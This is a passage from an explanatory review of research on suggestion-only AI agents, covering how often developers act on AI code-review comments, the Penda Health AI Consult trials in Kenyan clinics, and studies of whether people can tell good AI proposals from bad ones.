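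*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates from similar material. It examined 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. Developers resolved 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from Cursor's agent and 54.8% from OpenAI's Codex. The paper gives December 2023 as its cut-off date, which is too early for these agents, so the period it covers is unclear.

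"Resolved" here means that someone on the project clicked a button marking the discussion as resolved. That person may have fixed the problem, or may have disagreed and wanted to dismiss the comment. The measure also leaves out some accepted advice. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which the author of the code had replied, and found that 114 authors had accepted the agent's advice without clicking the button.

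In another 112 of those discussions, the author defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the author called the suggestion incorrect. A project's most experienced contributors made 72% of the defences. In one case, an agent reported that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was intended. An agent that sees only the code can mistake a deliberate choice for an error, just as the treasurer's agent would if the charity had left the insurance bill out of the total on purpose.

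Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined whether code authors did what review comments recommended. They found 22,326 comments by 16 AI review tools that projects can add to GitHub. For the main analysis, they compared 4,486 English-language comments from the four most popular tools, all on changes that the projects eventually merged, with 1,166 human comments from the same projects and period. They used one language model to judge whether each comment made a specific suggestion and another to judge whether later changes to the file carried it out. On 150 comments that people had already labelled, the two models correctly identified whether the author had acted on the comment about 91% of the time.

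Authors acted on 60% of the human comments, compared with 0.9%, 4.2%, 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from the four AI tools. The highest of the four rates was for an open-source reviewer from CodeRabbit, and its result depends greatly on the measure used. Authors acted on 25.7% of its comments that made a specific suggestion, and they later changed the file in 45% of cases.

These tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 model families, which are now well out of date. In the most popular tool, authors acted on 5.5% of specific suggestions when the project used a GPT-3.5 model and 16.4% when it used a GPT-4 model. Projects chose their own models, so other differences between projects may explain part of that rise, but better models very likely contributed. The low figures are therefore a poor guide to what current agents achieve.

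### Whether the problem went away

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, objects that neither a resolved discussion nor a changed line proves that anyone fixed the problem. One of the paper's targets is the practice of measuring success by the status of a discussion, as Cynthia and colleagues do. Alenezi gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, when it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four revisions:

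1. A programmer reformats the line. GitHub may now treat the comment as outdated, but the program still accepts −3.
2. The programmer adds a check for negative numbers. The reviewer's example now works, but the program still accepts zero.
3. The programmer moves the check into a separate function and gets it right.
4. Someone edits that function, and the program accepts zero again, although nobody has touched the line that the reviewer commented on.

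Checking for a changed line would count the first revision as a success, and testing only the reviewer's example would count the second as one. Neither check detects that the fault has returned in the fourth revision.

To see how such measures go wrong, Alenezi wrote small programs with known faults, simulated revision histories for 441 review comments, and tested the code after every revision. Under one rule, a problem counted as permanently solved once the commented line changed. This was wrong at 460 of the 631 points in the histories where the fault was still present, or 72.9%. (Copilot's resolution rate is the same number by coincidence.) The rule also failed to count 41 real repairs that left the commented line unchanged and added code around it.

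Alenezi chose how many cosmetic edits, partial repairs and later breakages to include, so the 72.9% is not an estimate of how often real projects close a discussion too early. In the experiment, running three tests for each problem, and repeating them whenever the relevant code changed, reduced the error rate to 11%. Repeating only the reviewer's own example left it at 37%.

The objection is weaker against the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues found. Reformatting a line would rarely bring it closer to the suggested code, and a change that the author reversed before the merge does not count. But adopting a suggestion that only partly fixes a problem still counts in full. The 16.6% is best read as the share of suggestions whose code entered the project, whether or not that code was correct.

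### Proposals nobody asked for

An agent that watches someone work has to choose when to make a suggestion, whereas an author who opens a pull request already expects comments. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied how much this timing matters. They added an assistant called ProAIDE to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, and 15 professional developers used it for five days of their normal work.

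ProAIDE offered advice on code quality after a developer gave the editor's AI a vague instruction, declined an edit that the AI had proposed, or made a *commit*, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history. Each time, a small notice appeared, and the developer could open the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

The notice appeared 229 times. Developers opened 52% of the 155 notices that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed a vague instruction. They opened 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit and dismissed 62%. One participant compared the notices after declined edits to advertisements. Another explained that just after a commit, developers still want to submit good code.

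Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, which fits Horvitz's advice to be surer before interrupting someone who is concentrating. But the offers also differed in content. ProAIDE offered to review finished work after a commit, whereas after a declined edit it offered more help to a developer who had just rejected the AI's last attempt. Some developers may have dismissed that second offer because they doubted the AI's help, rather than because it came at a bad time.

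Developers also often opened an offer without using it. In conversations the agent started, the researchers timed 33 suggestions that developers accepted or copied. If these were the only ones, developers used about one offer in seven.

The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Because the rates for each kind of offer stayed steady, Kuo and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure did not make the offers after commits less useful. But if the least interested developers stopped first, those who remained had been opening more than the average share of offers at the start, and a steady overall rate would mean that they had become less interested. The researchers kept the usage records anonymous, so the data can't show whether this happened. Some people may also have used Fleet on fewer days.

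Developers took 45.4 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion when ProAIDE had started the conversation, and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues infer that well-timed suggestions fit better with what the developer is already thinking about. They also point out that example snippets, which developers had to adapt, made up 42% of the suggestions when developers started the conversation and 15% when ProAIDE did. The rest were patches, which the editor could apply and display as a marked-up change. Adapting snippets probably accounts for part of the time difference.

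Less scrutiny could also explain the faster responses. People who ask a question already know what they want from the answer, but they may only glance at an unexpected patch before clicking. In a follow-up survey, only 27% of participants called the suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, which is some reason to expect that they read them carefully. However, the researchers collected no code, to protect participants' privacy, so nobody can check whether the quick decisions were good. Distinguishing a better fit from less scrutiny would require an experiment that planted known errors in some suggestions and measured how many of them developers caught at each response speed.

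### Offers at the end of an answer

Many assistants end a response by offering to do something else. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 real problems in projects the developers already knew. The agent made such an offer in 62% of its responses, and the developers replied to 7% of the offers. The developers sent 269 prompts, so if each prompt received one response, they replied to about 12 of about 167 offers.

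The same developers rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time. They had usually requested these changes, which were already on the screen for them to correct. In about half of their prompts about code, they asked the agent to correct something it had written. With a follow-up offer, by contrast, they had to consider a new task.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the offers failed because many were vague and because the agent often proposed moving on while its previous change still needed repair. Some offers may also have gone unread. One participant searched the web for a documentation link without noticing that the agent's long response already contained it.

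The 7% probably understates the offers' influence, since a developer could take up an idea without replying to it. The study also dates from early 2025, most of the participants were new to Cursor, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. A current agent might be better at judging when a task is finished. Even so, when 93% of an agent's offers go unanswered, its users are learning to skip the end of every message, including the rare one that contains a serious warning.

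### Timing, source, specificity and effort

Timing is the best-supported cause of higher uptake, mostly because of a comparison that predates language models. Facebook's Infer is a program that analyses code without running it to find faults, such as those that make an app crash. Developers fixed 0% of its warnings when Facebook's engineers delivered them as a list, outside the developers' normal work, but 70% when Infer commented on each change as its author submitted it for review. When Facebook announced that it was making Infer open source, it put the fix rate for these review comments at around 80%.

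The quality of the warnings can hardly explain a gap that large, because the warnings were of the same kind. But moving them into code review changed more than the timing. *Continuous Reasoning*, a blog summary of a paper by Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, says developers ignored the list partly because nobody wanted to return to old code and it was hard to work out who should fix each fault. During review, the author already has the code in mind and is clearly the person who should fix it.

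The list also competes with a developer's other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that warnings about code already in the project usually go into a task system, where one engineer can easily have hundreds of items waiting. The Infer comparison therefore supports combining the right moment, place and person. For the charity, that would mean showing a note to the colleague who is typing in the insurance bill, instead of sending the treasurer a list at the end of the month.

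The JetBrains study also compares different moments with the same group of developers, but what ProAIDE offered differed between those moments. Sun and colleagues found that, in the most popular tool they studied, developers acted on 12.8% of specific suggestions when someone had asked for the review and 6.8% when the tool ran automatically. This is a correlation, and people who ask for a review may already be more willing to act on one.

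Differences between projects or topics are unlikely to explain all of the gap in how often developers act on human and AI suggestions. Sun and colleagues compared comments from the same projects and periods, and Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap for suggestions about defects (53.7% for people, 16.7% for agents) and general improvements (59.2% and 16.8%). But the people and the agents made different suggestions, and the agents' were often wrong. A human reviewer may also be able to hold up the merge, while ignoring an agent usually has no consequences. Developers in these studies never saw the same suggestion under both a human name and an AI name, so the results cannot show that developers discount advice because it comes from a machine.

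The evidence that people act more often on specific proposals is only correlational. In the study by Sun and colleagues, people acted on 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from the two tools that commented on particular lines, and on 0.9% and 4.2% of those from the two that commented on whole files. But the tools also differed in other ways. CodeRabbit's prompt was more than 400 words long and included an instruction to avoid generalities, while the prompt for the most popular whole-file tool was little more than a request for a brief review. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the few follow-up offers that received replies were more specific than the rest, but about a dozen replies are weak evidence.

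People act more often on suggestions that take less effort to apply, and this is the most consistent correlation. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person resolved it or said that they had acted on it. They found that 75.5% of comments with ready-to-apply code were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without. After adjusting for the comment's length, clarity and type of explanation, comments with ready-to-apply code still had 62% higher odds of being useful, a larger increase than for any other feature they measured. Sun and colleagues found that people acted on 23.2% of the AI tools' specific suggestions when more than half of the comment was code, and on 4.2% when none of it was. For human comments, the figures were 89.9% and 71.2%.

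Even together, the features that Cynthia and colleagues measured only weakly predict which comments are useful. Given one useful comment and one that developers did not act on, their statistical model would pick out the useful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers may also write out the code mainly when the repair is simple, in which case people could be acting because the repair is simple rather than because the code is ready-made.

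An experiment could separate the two by randomly showing each suggestion in a set either with an "apply" button or as a description of the same change. The set would need to include some bad suggestions, because a button that makes good edits easier to accept does the same for bad ones.

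## An AI checker in Kenyan clinics

Studies of code review mostly stop once the code changes, so they can't show whether anyone benefited. Researchers have followed one medical tool, AI Consult, from what it detected to what clinicians did and how their patients fared. Penda Health, a private network, uses it in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and diagnoses and prescribes independently.

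AI Consult reads the notes that officers type into a patient's electronic record and points out possible mistakes. It cannot order a test or change a prescription, so it is a suggestion-only agent.

### From a button to a background check

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. An officer clicked a button, chose a type of advice and read the reply from an OpenAI model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used it in only about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports lower use, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months. The 60% figure may describe a later period.

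Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff and found that some officers skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. The researchers therefore recommended that designers look for ways to offer advice without waiting for clinicians to ask.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits in which an officer had called up the most detailed advice. In 62% of them, the officer still changed nothing in response. The doctors judged 115 of the replies (7.8%) potentially harmful, and officers at least partly adopted 58% of these, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice.

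That comparison may make the officers look worse than they were. Many of the replies that the doctors rated most harmful merely endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow good advice.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 replies and found none harmful. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 100 would contain no harmful replies, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

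### Five triggers and three colours

Since January 2025, AI Consult has run in the background of every eligible visit. Each time an officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a proposed action.

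- **Green** means no concern, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The blood test also showed anaemia, which the diagnosis left out. AI Consult pointed this out, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

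Yellow alerts can matter too. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Penda spent much of its development work deciding when the checker should interrupt. It first tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Checking too early produced complaints about unfinished notes. In one version, closing a red pop-up triggered another check of half-written notes, which could produce another red pop-up.

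Penda's staff adjusted the threshold for each colour mainly by rewriting the examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, remained grounds for a red alert. Staff became more lenient about gaps in a patient's history, because resolving every such alert would have required far longer notes than officers normally wrote. They also stopped AI Consult from asking for tests the clinics could not perform, or for children's blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure.

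Before the green tick was added, late in development, officers waited after each entry in case an alert was coming. Delays became a bigger problem once many officers used the system at once, and engineers had to rework it until replies averaged less than three seconds.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues could therefore compare the actions of officers who saw the alerts with those of officers who did not.

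The study's total is given as 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives the first group as 20,859, which matches the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the AI Consult group, both in the first month, while officers were getting used to the tool, and in the main study period after it.

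| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the main period, this meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so about half the treatment plans still contained an error by the panel's standards.

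The doctors could judge only what the officers wrote down. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. An officer who starts recording questions they had always asked will appear to make fewer errors, although the patient gets the same care. Fuller notes could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but they are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

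The doctors also often disagreed about what counted as an error. Because they did not know which group they were rating, their disagreement is more likely to have made a real difference look smaller than to have created a false one. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze the results, and the paper's authors include employees of OpenAI and Penda.

### Getting officers to respond

Penda tracked the share of visits that officers "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the notes still produced a red alert. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference.

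Managers then encouraged officers to respond. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others, and each officer learned their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among those without it.

Encouragement probably helped, but Penda did not randomise it. Engineers were also making the system faster and more reliable during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear properly. The study cannot separate the effect of encouragement from that of these repairs.

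A falling left-in-red rate is also an imperfect sign of better care, because the rate rises when an officer rightly overrules a bad alert. Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the doctors' ratings. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The treatment colours therefore tracked the error rate, but errors were still common when the check was green. The colours for the choice of tests had no clear relation to the error rate.

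The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues infer that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes without being alerted to them. Officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, which would lower the rate too.

Responding to AI Consult took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the call.

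Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about the AI Consult group and five about the other group, where officers couldn't see the tool's alerts so that the two groups could be compared. In three of the five, AI Consult had logged red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the officer had seen them. One of those three concerned a young adult with chest pain who died.

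In three of the seven reports from the AI Consult group, the system had given advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if followed. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen levels, died early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts. In three other reports, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. Reviewers found no case where its advice caused harm, but staff file reports only when they notice a problem.

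### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health began four days after the rollout study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

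The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, and the odds ratio compares the AI Consult group's odds with the other group's. It was 1.08 before adjustment and 0.77 after. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult, so the adjusted result points towards a benefit.

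The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Patients in the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. An imbalance like this can reverse the result of a comparison, as these invented numbers for two clinics show.

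| Treatment failures | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

At each clinic, treatment fails a quarter less often with AI Consult. The overall failure rate is still higher with AI Consult because most of its patients went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the tool. Something similar probably happened in the trial, although differences between officers may have contributed.

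The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with odds of failure anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher, or between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The raw figures do not establish harm either, because the groups differ by only eight failures and have different mixes of clinics.

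Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. According to the paper's abstract, AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", but the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the trial did not demonstrate a reduction.

### A thousand red alerts

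A panel of six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Uptake was therefore about 20% if only full responses count, and 77% if partial responses are included.

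The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses (71.6%) unjustified. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. Many had probably accepted one part of a recommendation and left out another that the panel thought mattered.

Some officers may have had good reasons that the panel could not see, since only the officers had examined the patients. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained that AI Consult kept flagging injections as red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Njeri told NPR that the advice helps her about half the time and is seldom wrong the rest of the time. Even so, such cases could account for most of the 71.6% only if the panel was badly mistaken, so the main problem with these alerts appears to have been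 that officers relied on them too little.

### Better records, unchanged outcomes

Health researchers distinguish the *process* of care (what clinicians do) from its *outcome* (what happens to patients). The trial found a clear improvement in the process as recorded. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. Several things could explain why outcomes did not clearly improve as well, and the researchers tested few of them.

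Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. This explains why the trial could not settle whether the checker helps patients, but it does not show that a benefit exists.

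Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial did not test this directly. It found no evidence that the effect differed by age group, by time of visit or for a few selected conditions, but each comparison included few treatment failures.

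Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues interpret the ratings as evidence of better care, but they found no clear difference in several actions, including the correct use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons had small samples. Officers do seem to have changed at least some of what they prescribed, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

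A trial in Nigeria also found changes in how care was delivered, without a clear benefit. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) report in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that AI assistance led to fewer negative tests for malaria but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. Detection of these conditions did not rise significantly.

The comparison group in Kenya may have performed unusually well. Penda already audited its officers' work, and officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. In the 2025 survey, one officer had noticed that AI Consult was improving the notes of colleagues who did not have it. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used an earlier version of the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that auditing and learning from colleagues may have improved the comparison group's work, but they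 did not test either explanation.

Fourteen days may also be too short. Treating the anaemia in OpenAI's example would be worthwhile, but few benefits would appear within two weeks. Other short-term measures can make good care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of other patients), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted. An officer who stops prescribing unnecessary antibiotics might therefore appear to be doing worse on this measure.

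Finally, officers may have followed too little of the advice for it to help. Penda's managers had pressed officers to respond during the 2025 rollout, but the trial added no incentives. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use may have weakened the effect, but they did not test whether patients did better when officers followed the advice. Comparing those patients with the rest would be misleading, because officers may pay more attention to alerts about sicker patients. Researchers could test this better by giving every officer AI Consult, coaching a randomly chosen group, and comparing the health of that group's patients with that of the other officers' patients.

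## Whether people can tell good proposals from bad

The Kenyan clinical officers left much good advice unused and adopted some that doctors judged potentially harmful. Under premise 3, users avoid both mistakes because they can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

| | The proposal is good | The proposal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| The user refuses or ignores it | Under-reliance | Correct decision |

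Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how studies measure this, warns against judging it by how often people agree with an AI. Agreement doesn't show whether people were right before they saw the advice, or whether the advice changed their minds.

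### Two treasurers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose Ana and Ben are treasurers of two charities. Each has an agent that makes 100 proposals in a year, 90 good and 10 bad (the numbers are invented).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, out of 90 | 78 | 72 |
| Bad proposals accepted, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All proposals accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that Ana is more careful than Ben. They accept the same share of proposals, but Ben accepts 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, so he does no better than if he chose at random.

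Ana is a good reviewer, yet she makes only 86 correct decisions (78 acceptances and 8 refusals), while someone who accepted everything would make 90. Whether her charity should give the agent write access depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $b$ be the benefit of applying a good change and $h$ the harm of applying a bad one. Compared with accepting everything, Ana's review loses 12 good changes and prevents 8 bad ones, so it is worthwhile when

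$$8h > 12b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > 1.5\,b.$$

A wrong formula that hides a deficit could easily do that much harm. Ben's review loses 18 good changes and prevents 2 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Neither calculation includes the hours they spend reviewing.

### When the reviewer does worse than the AI

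In many experiments the AI would have scored higher alone, and in a few the person would have too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was lying. Some people worked alone. Others saw three answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, and chose the final answer themselves. The researchers counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

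People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet on 65.3%. People who saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on 61.7%, slightly less than either. The table converts the paper's percentages into results per 1,000 questions.

| Correct human answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

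The suggestions helped people on the questions that Sonnet answered correctly, but they caught far fewer of its mistakes, with accuracy on those questions falling from 36.7% to 20.6%. In general, if the AI is right on a share $a$ of questions, and the person is right on a share $q_1$ of those and a share $q_0$ of the rest, the person's accuracy is

$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0.$$

The person improves on the AI only when the mistakes they correct, $(1-a)\,q_0$, outnumber the right answers they spoil, $a\,(1-q_1)$. Here people corrected 71 of Sonnet's mistakes and spoiled 107 of its right answers.

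The small overall fall is weak evidence that suggestions do harm. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and one set of 300 factual questions more than accounts for the fall. Accuracy on that set dropped by 26 points. The assistant could not search the web for those questions, although the version of Sonnet that the study scored separately could. In a second method, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. People using this method scored 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone and two points above people working alone.

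People working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed agent plans, compared with 81.2% when they had suggestions from Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini's method. The drop is more convincing because it occurred with both methods. People became better at recognising safe plans, so an average over both kinds of plan would partly hide the drop.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a more encouraging overall result but a similar weakness. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people the two likeliest answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They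 had mostly learned the right answer from the model, which is useful but takes a different skill from noticing when the model is wrong.

### What many experiments show together

The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. Combinations tended to do better than the person alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in making decisions and the gains in creating content, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss.

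Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that output a single prediction. In October 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a follow-up limited to generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers and having almost no overlap with the first. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35.

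Whether a suggestion-only agent improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Working together was 14 points better than the person alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. Someone who would otherwise work alone should want such an assistant, while someone choosing between a suggestion-only agent and one with write access would have reason to prefer write access, unless the person's corrections prevented the most serious mistakes. The calculation for Ana weighs mistakes by how serious they are, which a meta-analysis of accuracy doesn't normally do.

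The newer synthesis also has weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the 0.35 is based on a small and possibly unusual part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways that explain the result.

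*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theory of why adding a person can make results worse. It centers on *correlation neglect*, in which people treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence although it rests partly on the same information as their own. Suppose the bank's export omits a payment, and both the treasurer and her agent work from that export. They will reach the same wrong balance, and their agreement will make her more confident in it. In the model, a weak AI does more harm than good because people misuse its opinion in this way, and a very strong AI does best with no person involved. There can be a range of AI strength between these two in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, and this range shrinks as they share more information.

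A person and an AI together can do better than either alone if something other than the person's judgement decides whose answer to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a rule that chose between human and AI answers according to confidence reached 90.3% accuracy on a fact-checking task, more than people or the AI alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 versions of such rules on their wider set of questions, and on average even the best rule for each version did 0.3 points worse than the better single source.

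### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can run an agent's code, which ought to make bad proposals easier to spot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which put its code straight into the file. Participants could inspect, test and change the code before submitting it.

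The researchers arranged for each programmer to receive two correct solutions, two with a *silent defect* and two with a visible failure. Every solution went through basic checks that the programmer had to pass but could not read. Code with a visible failure failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code was right.

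Programmers readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, but each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Most of the programmers who missed a defect had tried to check the code. One task was to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the fault, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far programmers got with each of the 71 defects:

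- In 6 cases, they relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, they did something general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 40, they tested a specific risk that the requirements raised. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. They recognised what it meant in 30, and they fixed the defect in 26.
- They found and fixed the other 2 by reading and editing the code.

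In five cases, then, the evidence of the fault was on the screen and the programmer didn't see its significance.

After each task, programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a programmer had reviewed the code properly.

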